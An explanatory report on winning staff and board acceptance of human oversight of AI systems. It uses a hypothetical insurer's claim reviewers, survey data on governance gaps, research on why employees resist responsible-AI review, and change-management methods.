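# Building staff and board acceptance of AI oversight

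## What AI oversight asks of people and how far organisations fall short

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system, question its outputs, and can correct, override or stop it. Examples include a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses that software helped to produce and a claims handler who reopens an insurance decision that a model got wrong. Lawmakers have started to demand such oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that many fields now regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard.

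A legal duty can make someone responsible for overseeing an AI system. Whether that person checks its outputs closely, reports problems, and gets a superior's backing to correct them depends on many people, most of whom have other work to do. Directors must ask for evidence, executives must fund oversight and abide by its findings, and staff must check outputs and act when something is wrong. Winning their acceptance is as much a problem for an ordinary insurer as for the laboratories that build the most capable models.

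### Oversight, buy-in, compliance and accountability

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to choose these people, train them and give them a place in its structure. Under this definition, oversight is effective if it leads to fewer and less severe harms, so appointing reviewers does not by itself show that it works. The least demanding aim of oversight is for a person to take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Detecting errors is harder, because the person has to spot a bad output that looks like all the others. The most demanding aim is for people and the system together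 to do better than either would alone.

Researchers disagree about how much the term "human oversight" covers. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) restricts it to supervision by someone with the authority to influence the system. It excludes performance monitoring and engineering decisions, even when the same person does them. Gaube and colleagues also count a developer who watches for declining accuracy and retrains the model as an overseer, but one who works over a longer timescale. The broader definition suits a company better, because a reviewer who keeps correcting the same mistake needs someone else to fix its cause.

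Buy-in is the willingness to carry out and submit to oversight when nobody is enforcing it. It includes submitting to oversight because the people who run a project, and gain from its speed, have to accept being stopped. Compliance is conduct that satisfies a rule, whatever the motive. A reviewer who must look at every referred claim within a day can comply by quickly clicking "approve" on all of them. Approving a system's outputs like this, without examining them, is called rubber-stamping. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) argues on conceptual grounds that oversight depends on people's motives, awareness and ability to recognise when a case calls for judgement, and that a procedural checkpoint supplies none of these.

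Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's decisions to someone who can impose consequences. An organisation can create that duty with a memo, but it cannot make someone morally responsible that way. *Don't blame me* (2026) gives the usual philosophical view that a person is morally responsible for a bad outcome only if their actions led to it and they understood the situation well enough. In the paper's experiment, which involved a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. A company that names an accountable reviewer but gives them no real options should expect the reviewer to feel the same way. Gaube and colleagues call the result an illusion of human control, in which people are given responsibility for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

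How much of the work can willingness do? Sterz and colleagues propose that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough to see the risk and to know what would avert it.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive.
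- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

On their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough for moral responsibility, which yields the slogan "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions."

An overseer's buy-in is roughly the condition of fitting intentions, so on this account it is necessary but far from sufficient. The other conditions depend largely on other people. Sterz and colleagues say an overseer can lack causal power because a stop button is broken, or because nobody in the workplace takes the human's actions into account by default. In the second case, buy-in is also missing higher up in the organisation. Their example of failing self-control is dull, uneventful supervision, during which a normal person's mind will wander, and managers decide how dull the job is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight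 of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely, but concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

### An insurer with ten reviewers

A hypothetical insurer has 1,200 staff and an AI system that decides 1,000 claims a day. Ten reviewers supervise the system, which gets 30 claims wrong each day by refusing valid ones or paying invalid ones. This 3% error rate might look good in a presentation to the board, but it amounts to 7,500 wrong decisions over a working year of 250 days.

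The ten reviewers do what Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight. They examine the claims that the system refers to them, spot errors, and correct the decision before the payment or refusal letter goes out. They need to stay attentive on the hundredth file of the week, and they need some nerve to contradict a system that is right 97% of the time.

Developers have a slower job, which the same framework calls systemic oversight. They decide which claims go to a person and what the reviewer sees on the screen. They also have to treat a run of corrections as evidence that the model needs work, which is hard if they built the model and think the reviewers are pedantic. Compliance officers check whether the company is meeting its legal and contractual obligations and can insist on changes, such as retraining, if it is not.

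Managers set the reviewers' quota of files and decide whether a reviewer who spends twenty minutes on a difficult claim is careful or slow. When the claims department disputes a correction, a manager usually decides the outcome. Gaube and colleagues group these matters under organisational factors: available time, resources, and clear responsibilities for and between the people involved.

Executives have to fund oversight and then act on what reviewers find. Paying ten salaries is easier than switching the system off in the busiest month of the year, which may be the only safe course if reviewers report that it is mishandling a whole class of claims. Directors are furthest from the files, and their job is to ask questions that a written policy cannot answer, such as how many of the 30 errors the reviewers caught last month and who decided that the rest were tolerable. A board that approves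 the system without asking shows everyone below it that the answers matter little.

### Why working technology is not enough

For the insurer to correct a wrong decision, five things have to happen in order. The values here are assumptions, chosen to be plausible and fairly generous:

1. The system routes the wrong decision to a reviewer (0.9).
2. The reviewer actually examines it (0.8).
3. Having examined it, the reviewer notices the error (0.7).
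4. Having noticed it, the reviewer acts (0.8).
5. The manager or department concerned upholds the correction (0.9).

Each number is a conditional probability, the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have succeeded, so their product is the chance that the whole chain holds:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.36

Of the 30 wrong decisions, 27 reach a reviewer. Reviewers examine about 22 of those, notice the error in 15 and act on 12, and 11 of the corrections remain in place. Although no single step looks bad, the insurer lets 19 wrong decisions through every day.

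If the developers perfected the routing, so that every wrong decision reached a reviewer, the share corrected would rise from 36% to 40%, or one more claim a day. The table compares that with the effects of changes elsewhere in the chain.

| Change to the chain | Share of errors corrected | Corrected per day, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 11 |
| Routing raised to 1.0 | 40% | 12 |
| Noticing raised to 0.95 | 49% | 15 |
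| Examination, action and upholding each raised to 0.95 | 54% | 16 |
| Noticing, examination, action and upholding each raised to 0.95 | 73% | 22 |

Examination, action and upholding are the steps that depend most on willingness. A reviewer has to be willing to open the file and say that the system is wrong, and a manager has to be willing to let the correction stand. Improving these three steps corrects four more claims a day than perfect routing does.

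The comparison somewhat overstates the importance of willingness, because it improves three steps on that side and only routing on the other. Routing also started at 0.9, with little room to improve. Improving noticing would help more than improving any other single step, and noticing depends on skill and tools at least as much as goodwill. A reviewer needs to know what a bad decision looks like, and a display that shows the system's uncertainty or the reasons for its output may help. Sterz and colleagues describe mixed evidence on how well people do this. People often rely too heavily on automated outputs and miss errors, which is known as automation bias, but in other studies operators caught the system's mistakes. Aids such as training and confidence scores have helped inconsistently.

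Improving the model can also prevent more errors than improving the review. If the developers halved the errors to 15 a day and nothing else changed, fewer than 10 would get through, compared with about 14 with the original model and the more willing staff. This assumes the remaining errors are as easy to notice as the old ones, but they may well be harder to notice because reviewing is duller when errors are rarer. The calculation is therefore no reason to neglect the technology. But even a technically flawless handover leaves most of the errors in place if the reviewers do not look or nobody backs them.

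The insurer also cannot treat the five numbers as independent. The easiest way to perfect the routing is to send all 1,000 claims to the ten reviewers, but each would then have 100 files a day, or less than five minutes per file in an eight-hour shift, and the value for examination would soon fall below 0.8. The calculation also omits the errors and bias that oversight can itself introduce, which Gaube and colleagues point out. If the reviewers wrongly reversed 11 sound decisions a day, they would offset the errors they correct, at least by a simple count. To get real values for the five steps, the insurer has to test its reviewers.

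### How far real organisations fall short

The adoption-accountability gap is the difference between how widely an organisation uses AI and how far named people answer for the results. Nearly all the evidence on it comes from surveys in which people describe themselves or their employers. Their answers are decent evidence of what they know, such as whether they have been told about a policy or who is responsible for a decision. Embarrassing answers are also fairly persuasive, since few executives would invent a breach of their own company's rules, and the true rate of such breaches is probably higher than the reported one. The surveys cannot measure how many errors an organisation's overseers catch. A survey taken once also cannot establish that good governance makes a company grow, though some publishers of these surveys suggest it does, and several of them sell help with governance.

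Boards have been more ready to approve AI spending than to set expectations for governing it. In Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report*, three in four boards had approved major AI investments, but 48% had not set expectations for AI governance and 46% had not made AI risk part of their continuing oversight. The accounting and advisory firm surveyed 950 senior business leaders in ten industries, 100 of them in insurance, between 23 February and 18 March 2026. *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*, published by Insurance Business, describes the respondents as American. The report also states that fewer than half of boards have set governance expectations, but if 48% have not, as many as 52% have, so "about half" is safer.

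The respondents were executives and people who report to them: 390 from operations, 313 from finance, 234 from information technology, and 13 chief executives or managing partners. The figures therefore reflect how executives see their boards, and directors may see themselves differently. Executives also differed among themselves. Regulatory and compliance uncertainty around AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, worried 54% of chief operating officers but only 20% of the chief information and technology officers who typically deploy them. Only one organisation in five had a tested plan for an AI failure, though nearly three in four were giving agents access to their data and processes.

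Grant Thornton sells advice on closing the gap its report describes, and two of its inferences deserve suspicion. The report cites governance failures as a leading cause of disappointing results from AI because 46% of respondents chose "governance or compliance barriers", as the Journal of Accountancy's *AI and governance issues* words the answer. Some of those executives may have been complaining of too much governance. Only 11% named risk and compliance as the function most in need of attention, which fits either reading. The report also presents governance as a source of growth. Among organisations with fully integrated AI, 58% reported revenue growth from it and 74% were very confident of passing an independent governance audit within 90 days, against 15% and 7% of those still running pilots. A note in the report describes these as the same organisations at different stages of one journey,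 but the survey ran for less than four weeks and compared different companies. Large, rich or well-run companies may be more likely to have fully integrated AI, revenue growth from it and confidence in their governance.

Below the board, many leaders report that responsibility for AI decisions is inconsistent or unclear. The Conference Board, a business research and membership organisation, published a survey of 775 leaders in several countries, with 20 interviews, in November 2026. According to *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says* (Sugue, 2026), nearly two-thirds said that their organisations used AI across several functions or had built it deeply into daily operations, and 37% said that ownership of AI-related leadership decisions was inconsistent or unclear. Clear ownership or formal governance was far more common in organisations where AI was highly integrated (85%) than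 in those still exploring it (26%).

The heaviest users report the clearest ownership, which complicates the usual account of companies adopting AI faster than they can control it. Companies may work out who is responsible as they go, or only those with clear lines of responsibility may get as far as integrating AI. Either way, 15% of the heaviest users did not report clear ownership, and their systems affect the most decisions. Some 38% of the leaders also expected fewer middle managers, and 36% expected fewer frontline managers and project leaders, while the volume of AI-generated work that leaders must review was growing. At the invented insurer, those managers and project leaders would decide whether a correction stands.

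Nearly all large American companies have a formal AI policy, but these policies are less binding than they appear. EY surveyed 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than a billion dollars and announced the results on 15 September as evidence of an "AI governance gap" (EY, 2026). Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, reports that 98% had a formal AI governance policy, 26% could not detect unauthorised AI agents inside their own systems, and 36% had already suffered an AI incident with material harm. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, reports that 47% of these decision-makers knew that their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster. With 202 respondents, that figure would have a margin of error of about seven points either way even if EY had drawn its sample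 at random. But respondents had little incentive to overstate their own organisation's failings, so "at least two in five" is probably a fair reading for companies of this size.

Decoupling is when a formal policy has little to do with daily practice. The 98% and 47% figures look much like decoupling, though one bypass under deadline pressure does not prove that a policy has no effect. Neely also reports the encouraging result that 92% of companies that put deployments through formal assurance review found problems, and that the reviews changed decisions. The finding is plausible, but it is also the one most convenient for a firm that sells assurance. EY's *Know Your AI* (2023) is a sales page for services that strengthen AI accountability.

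EY's other polls of the year had similar results. In March, EY (2026) reported that 85% of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting, and that 52% of department-level AI initiatives ran without formal approval or oversight. In December, EY published a larger survey with Oxford Economics, covering 1,754 senior business and government leaders. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* reports that 41% said their organisations let AI agents make or approve material business decisions, and 6% had what EY calls an "agentic chain of control". That term requires monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents, so the other 94% may well have some controls.

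Employees give the least flattering account, and they are the only group here describing their own conduct. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. KPMG paid for part of the work and, like its competitor EY, sells governance services, which it markets as "Trusted AI". But the University of Melbourne team ran the study independently, and its size and academic authorship make it the strongest of these surveys. Its weakness is that the fieldwork, which ran from November 2024 to January 2025, predates much of the present use of AI agents at work.

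The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, such as uploading sensitive company information to public tools. 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Only 47% had received any training in AI, and 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Some policies surely never reach the people they govern, but the gap between this 40% and EY's 98% does not by itself show how many, because EY asked senior people at very large American companies, nearly two years later, about AI governance in general.

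Gillespie and colleagues found that most employees used free public tools rather than ones their employer provided. This is called shadow AI when the employer has not approved the tools or does not know about them. Executive surveys cannot fully capture it, because 57% of employees said that they hid their use of AI and presented its output as their own work. In the global sample, 58% of employees regularly used AI at work. If the invented insurer were similar, about 700 of its 1,200 staff would be doing so, while its ten reviewers monitored the claims system.

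## Find out who resists oversight and why

People who use AI every week are hardly opposed to it, but they may still resist oversight. More than half of the employees Gillespie and colleagues surveyed hid their use of AI. On the other hand, a claims handler who distrusts the insurer's claims system may be happy to check its work. A company that calls all these people "resistant to change" will probably choose a remedy that suits only some of them.

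### Resistance to AI and resistance to its oversight

*Confronting and alleviating AI resistance in the workplace*, a conceptual review, defines resistance to AI as employees' refusal or unwillingness to adopt and work with AI systems. It divides this resistance into fear, inefficacy (roughly, feeling unable to cope with the technology) and antipathy. The causes it lists include job insecurity, complicated technology, and threats to people's autonomy and professional identity. Its remedies are to make AI more accessible, use it to assist people in their work, and establish it as legitimate.

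None of this would help with a manager who loves the claims system and resents the ten reviewers for slowing it down. It could even do harm, because a reviewer who has learned to trust the system has less reason to look for its mistakes.

Enthusiastic users can have their own reasons to avoid scrutiny. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports that 94% of American knowledge workers use AI at work, and that roughly three in four talk openly about it. In Atlassian's experiment with nearly 1,000 such workers, participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a hypothetical colleague for a high-profile project if the colleague disclosed using AI, even when the work was identical. This research comes from a workplace software vendor, but it suggests why someone might hide AI use without objecting to any rule.

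*If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) describes workers who worried about disclosing their AI use even though they saw that it was common around them. It also cites research in which people's reports of their own use were up to 40% lower than their reports of other people's. Some of that gap may exist because people overestimate how much their colleagues use AI. In an earlier survey for *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 of the 180 language-model users who responded said they had used one secretly.

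### Why people resist oversight

The best-documented reason people resist oversight is that it takes time from work their employers value more. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of responsible AI (RAI), the industry's name for work on the fairness, safety, transparency and accountability of AI systems. The team started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found no new relevant papers. Every study had to use interviews, surveys, workshops or similar methods with people who work with AI in industry. Two reviewers annotated the papers, and the whole team helped sort the findings into themes.

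More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies gave RAI work a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners described understaffed teams and said product developers set schedules that left time only for superficial checks. Leaders often pushed back when RAI work would cost money or delay a launch. Some employees responded by moving to better-resourced work, while others stayed but feared their reviews were turning into box-ticking. Giving RAI work low priority therefore prevents willing employees from doing it and makes them less willing.

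The review found that awareness rose markedly over the same period. Studies from 2019 to 2022 often found developers who did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their jobs, while participants in later studies could usually explain why they matter. If people already know this and still skip an oversight review to meet a launch deadline, another awareness campaign is unlikely to help much.

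People who seem unwilling to take part in oversight may lack the skills for it. Deng and colleagues also report that more than 120 papers describe practitioners without enough expertise or training for responsible AI work. A developer who leaves the fairness section of a form blank may not know how to complete it.

The figure of 120 is the number of papers that mention a problem, not an estimate of how many companies have it. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with 27 participants on average, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. This evidence shows that the complaint is common among the people researchers talk to, but not how much oversight would improve if a company gave it priority. The studies also concentrate on a few roles, such as machine-learning engineers and RAI specialists, and the specialists are especially likely to notice when a company neglects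 their work.

Only nine papers included participants from Asia. The search closed in August 2025, and most of the studies concern older predictive systems rather than generative AI. All nine reviewers had published papers that met the inclusion criteria, and five of them work at Microsoft Research. The studies mostly cover people who build AI, so applying the findings to the insurer's ten reviewers is an extrapolation. It is a fairly safe one, because a daily quota of files can leave too little time for careful checking, much as a launch date does.

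Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, show how this pressure feels to the people who have to argue against it. They interviewed 25 people, mainly current or former ethics workers at technology companies. The product teams these workers dealt with were mostly agreeable. One interviewee recalled no antagonism, only pressure to get the product out. Another had interned at a company whose business depended on user engagement. His team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by adding friction to make it safer, and he never saw strong enough evidence. The launch needed no comparable proof, so without that evidence the company did not choose the safer option.

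#### Oversight seems irrelevant

Some employees have time for oversight but see no point in it. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI (RAI) processes. Between April and November 2023, they sat in on three governance team meetings, eight project meetings, and four working sessions between a governance specialist and a data scientist. They also interviewed two governance specialists and three data scientists, and spoke informally with two developers.

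The governance team seems to have done most things right. It supplied templates, training and step-by-step instructions, coached people, and followed up on their progress, but the data scientists largely ignored it. One of them completed only the data sources section of a system design template, because it helped with her immediate task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Responsible AI came up once, in passing, in the project meetings that governance staff attended. One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if someone made her, and another team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

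When Nahar and colleagues asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the answer was "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". Some projects do carry little risk, so this could have been correct, but the data scientist said it without stopping to think. The researchers suspect that news coverage had taught people to associate responsible AI only with race and gender, so that a project involving neither seemed safe, but they did not test this.

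The researchers call these employees non-champions, meaning people with neither a prior motive nor a formal role in promoting responsible AI. Their case is useful because the company did support its staff, so the usual excuse of a lack of support does not apply. However, the study covers only one organisation, and the researchers could not record meetings and saw little of the daily work between them. The organisation had also enlisted the researchers to strengthen its governance, so the data scientists may have seen them as another source of paperwork. Three of the researchers later worked on the 161-study review, so the two works are not fully independent.

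Ali and colleagues found a simpler version of the same problem, in which people can't willingly submit to a review because they have never heard of it. They contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company.

#### Oversight threatens autonomy, status or safety from blame

A director at a large technology company, whom Ali and colleagues call Siva, bristled when they asked whether he had ever consulted its fairness team. He replied that each team had its own standards and that small teams could not keep auditing every product. He also said he had never noticed an ethics problem near a launch, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Other product teams reacted defensively to criticism, or assumed that any fairness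 measure would make their models less accurate. One ethics worker had often heard this worry but had not seen it come true.

The evidence that status drives such reactions is weaker than the evidence about time, because Siva is only one person and the researchers inferred his motives from his manner. His point about small teams is also reasonable, whatever his reason for making it.

Ethics staff often lack the authority to insist on changes, so they depend on charm and contacts. A former engineer and ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when an ethical problem threatens a launch. One worker avoids the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offers to help teams make a better product. Another repeatedly needs engineers' help but has to avoid asking too often. Frequent reorganisations break up the relationships these workers build, and one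 intern had three bosses in three months. In a survey of algorithm auditors cited by Ali and colleagues, 80% had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

Someone in such a job can be blamed by both sides. One interviewee, who had started the AI ethics work at his company, left because he expected to have to blow the whistle if a problem surfaced near a launch, and he saw no protection for whistleblowers. Another said it was risky to argue loudly for slowing down. Several said that colleagues from marginalised backgrounds faced more of this pressure.

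Fear also affected the study. The researchers approached more than 150 people. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy, and four of the 25 who talked refused to be recorded. Those who agreed may have been unusually unhappy, or freer to speak because they had already left. Even so, fear of blame can deter an overseer who believes in the work, and the company may have caused that fear by assigning responsibility badly.

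#### Oversight looks insincere or is badly designed

Staff who see a colleague complete a risk assessment after the launch will doubt that the next one matters. Practitioners in many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed worried that documentation had become a compliance exercise, and some called fairness evaluations performative or "ethics washing". The review also cites research on companies that adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations. Sometimes this cynicism is accurate, and better communication will not cure it because staff already understand the situation.

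A person can also want oversight but object to a particular control. The insurer's reviewers might oppose a twelve-question form for every referred claim because it takes time they need to read the file. Much research supports such objections. More than 100 papers in the review found RAI policies, processes or tools too abstract to apply to real AI development. Many tools check only a model's outputs and don't help with earlier stages, such as labelling the data. Ali and colleagues heard that some engineers responded to a fairness toolkit by asking what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and that there was often no clear answer.

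Late review is another design fault. One ethics worker thought most of the anger at reviews would disappear if they started early, when a team can still change direction easily. A few companies in the same study had introduced mandatory impact assessments at the start of development, with a committee to approve sensitive uses. Interviewees at those companies usually viewed the assessments favourably.

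### When resistance carries information

Managers commonly treat resistance as an irrational reaction by the people who have to change. *Resistance to change* (Ford, Ford and D'Amelio, 2008) calls this a one-sided story that favours the leaders of a change. It argues that leaders help to cause resistance by what they do and fail to do, and that resistance can be a resource. *Decoding Resistance to Change* (2009) sets out the practical case, drawing on companies that Ford and Ford had studied or advised.

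They argue that resistance depends on who is looking, because one manager can see resistance in much the same behaviour that another sees as interest. Three managers at an insurance company each held a meeting to announce a new system for managing performance. One got many questions and felt interrogated. Another got none and complained of stonewalling. The third also got many questions, promised to find the answers he did not have, and called the meeting energising.

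Leaders can also cause real resistance. At a hospital, an executive assumed that her colleagues had explained a new computer system to their staff. They had avoided the subject, so employees had heard only rumours, and the launch meetings turned hostile. At a vehicle service organisation, supervisors who had individually asked for new technology objected to it as a group. A previous manager had promised four men promotions and pay rises if they learned a new system in eight weeks. They learned it but received neither. The sceptics began to change their minds only after the current head apologised and secured the promised titles and whatever pay rises the budget allowed.

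Finally, objectors may know something that the planners do not. A chief operating officer wanted to merge two groups of engineers, and the manager of one group repeatedly opposed him, but nobody could follow his objections. In private, the manager explained that his engineers worked mainly with the maintenance staff in the plants, and that the head of maintenance was ready to resign over the merger. The manager proposed a half-day meeting of all the engineering teams every two weeks, which met the company's goals better than the merger would have.

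This reasoning works well when leaders and objectors want the same result, as the two men in the last story did. Disputes about oversight often lack that shared aim, because oversight exists partly to protect people who are absent from the discussion. Suppose the insurer's sales director earns a bonus on the number of automated decisions and objects to letting reviewers suspend the system. The director may know the business well, which will make the objection more persuasive but no sounder. Customers whose claims were wrongly refused will not be at the meeting to reply.

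The argument is also weak where people are indifferent. The data scientists Nahar and colleagues observed did not criticize the templates or propose better ones. Their silence suggested that the templates had failed to engage them, but it didn't show what to change.

Ford and Ford conclude that "it doesn't really matter why" people resist a change, though they concede that resistance can be irrational or self-serving and that they had met many people who opposed a change only because it did not suit them. For oversight, the reason matters a great deal, because redesigning the control would reward the sales director for holding out, while simply enforcing it would alienate the reviewers who had found a real fault in their form. Ford and Ford's evidence is also a set of anecdotes in which listening helped, and it includes no case in which a leader listened sympathetically and ended up with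 a control too weak to work.

A more cautious version survives these objections. Warrick (2025), in *Revisiting resistance to change and how to manage it*, quotes an older article by Lawrence, who held that resistance is neither good nor bad in itself, may or may not be well founded, and always calls for further inquiry. Looking into an objection does not commit anyone to giving way. It is most useful to ask an objector for a specific failure that someone else can check and an alternative that would protect the same people at least as well. The manager of the plant engineers could supply both. If the objection is really about time, it should fade once the company provides the time.

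### How to find the cause

Interviews are the natural place to start, and they need to cover every role because people in different roles can see the same company very differently. Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that product teams were friendly but short of time, while Siva, another interviewee, said there was nothing to discuss. Interviewing only one side would have produced a simple but misleading diagnosis.

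Questions about recent events are harder to answer with a slogan than questions about attitudes. The insurer could ask reviewers what happened the last time they contradicted the system, and developers which review last changed a model. It could ask managers what they did about a reviewer who fell behind on files, and executives what they had delayed or paid for because of a finding. The interviewer should come from outside the person's line of management and should expect mixed feelings, since a manager can sincerely support oversight and still dread its effect on this month's figures. Piderit (2000), in *Rethinking Resistance and Recognizing Ambivalence*, argued that people's responses to a change have several dimensions and are not simply for or against it.

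Observation can reveal what nobody thinks to mention. Nahar and colleagues attended 15 meetings and working sessions over eight months, and most companies could do the same. An observer can note how often anyone raises a risk, who raises it, and whether anyone acts on it. People tend to behave better when someone is watching, so it is telling that responsible AI hardly came up even with governance staff present. Observers can also check file dates. If a team's risk assessments all date from after its launches, the team is probably writing them for show.

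Once interviews have suggested the likely causes, an anonymous survey can estimate how common each one is. It should ask about each cause separately, because a single question on "support for AI governance" would not distinguish employees who have no time for oversight from those who think it is a charade. It should also ask whether people know how to do the checks. Protecting anonymity takes care in small groups. If the insurer published results for its ten reviewers by age or length of service, their manager could probably work out who said what.

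### Counting hidden AI use with a list experiment

Employees may not answer honestly about unapproved AI tools even in an anonymous survey, since they have to trust that it is anonymous. A list experiment lets people answer without revealing whether the sensitive statement applies to them. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used one with 1,386 Vietnamese undergraduates, whose universities could expel them for repeated cheating. The estimated share who had cheated or intended to cheat with ChatGPT was almost three times the share who admitted it when asked directly.

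The insurer could run one with 400 randomly chosen employees, split at random into two groups of 200. The control group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have worked here for more than five years" and "I travelled to work by train last week". The treatment group sees the same four plus "In the past month I have used an AI tool that the company has not approved". Employees report only how many of the statements are true for them, not which ones.

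Suppose that the control group reports 1.9 true statements on average and the treatment group 2.3, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Because chance decided who went into which group, the harmless statements should contribute about the same to both averages. The difference therefore estimates the share of people for whom the fifth statement is true:

2.3 − 1.9 = 0.4, or 40%

The standard error of the difference is √(1²/200 + 1²/200) = 0.1. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 20% to 60%.

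That range is wide because the added secrecy makes the estimate less precise. If 200 people had answered a direct question honestly and 40% had said yes, the margin would have been about 7 points either way instead of 20. Even if the insurer surveyed all 1,200 employees in two groups of 600, the margin would be about 11 points. To estimate how much people conceal, the insurer could ask another 200 employees the direct question. If 20% admitted using unapproved tools, the list estimate would be twice as high, but the difference would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. A team of ten reviewers is too small for the method to be useful.

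A double list gives a more precise estimate from the same number of people. Everyone answers two different lists, and the sensitive statement appears on the first list for half the people and on the second for the other half. Averaging the two estimates would cut the insurer's margin of error from 20 points to about 14 if people's answers to the two lists were unrelated.

The result also depends on three assumptions, which Nguyen and Goto set out:

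- Chance alone decides who sees which list.
- People count truthfully.
- Adding the sensitive statement does not change how they answer the others.

The second assumption is less likely to hold when all four harmless statements are true of someone, because answering "five" would reveal that the fifth is true as well. The insurer should therefore choose some harmless statements that are true of most people and some that are true of few, and test them first.

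Even a careful list experiment can miss most of the behavior it is meant to measure. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, surveyed 2,500 people who take part in paid online studies. When asked directly, 11.3% said they had ever used AI to help complete one. A double list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2%, not significantly higher. The researchers also examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 other participants, all weekly users, and found that 68% had used it for this purpose at least once.

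About 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If they resembled the 408, at least 43% of the whole sample (0.63 × 0.68) should have counted the statement as true, about three times the list estimate. Some had probably forgotten, since AI helped with only 1% of the submissions in the histories, and others may not have thought of a quick query as help. A list experiment removes the fear of exposure but doesn't correct for poor memory or a different understanding of the statement. The insurer's 40% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. The insurer should also ask about a short, recent period and name the kinds of tool it means.

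### Matching the remedy to the cause

The evidence for the causes is stronger than for the remedies, most of which are inferences from what went wrong. Several causes can also affect the same person, so the insurer should try a remedy on one team and check whether behaviour changes before extending it to everyone.

| Cause of resistance | Typical sign | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight seems irrelevant | People answer "no concerns" without looking | Show them harms that their own system could cause |
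| Oversight takes time from work that earns rewards | Reviews slip whenever a deadline approaches | Build review time into schedules and quotas, and count it in performance goals |
| Oversight threatens autonomy or status | A team insists that its own checks are enough | Let the team help to design the checks, but have someone outside it judge the results |
| Oversight exposes people to blame | People raise concerns privately but never in writing | Protect those who object, and make clear who decides |
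| Oversight looks insincere | Assessments carry dates after the launch | Keep earlier promises, and act visibly on a finding that costs money |
| The control is badly designed | Objectors name a specific fault and suggest an alternative | Correct the control and test it again |
| People lack the skill | Willing staff leave sections blank or misread results | Provide training and expert help |
| Someone gains from avoiding scrutiny | The objection survives every reasonable redesign | Have someone with no stake decide, then enforce the decision |

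## Choose a method of organisational change

The insurer now has a list of remedies but no order in which to apply them. If it trains its ten reviewers before it changes their quota, they will learn to spot errors but have no time to look for them. Three well-known methods of organisational change prescribe an order: Kurt Lewin's three stages, John Kotter's eight steps, and ADKAR, which the consultancy Prosci sells. Each has a different starting point because each is based on a different idea of why people change.

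### Where each method would begin

The psychologist Kurt Lewin thought that habits persist because opposing forces hold them in balance. A factory team's output stays level, for example, because the wish for more money pushes it up while the strain of harder work holds it down. In Lewin's model, as Burnes explains in *The Origins of Lewin's Three Step Model of Change* (2019), change takes three stages. Unfreezing upsets the balance, moving brings the group to a new way of behaving, and freezing protects the new behaviour against relapse. Lewin warned that a group often improves after a "shot in the arm" but soon returns to its old level.

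Under Lewin's method, the insurer would start by listing the forces that act on its reviewers. Professional pride and the law push them to read each file properly. The quota, the tedium and a manager who sides with the claims department push them not to. The insurer could add pressure to read properly or weaken the opposing forces. Lewin usually preferred the second, so the insurer should lower the quota before it sends a stern memo. The method assumes that people mostly do what their situation and their group make easy.

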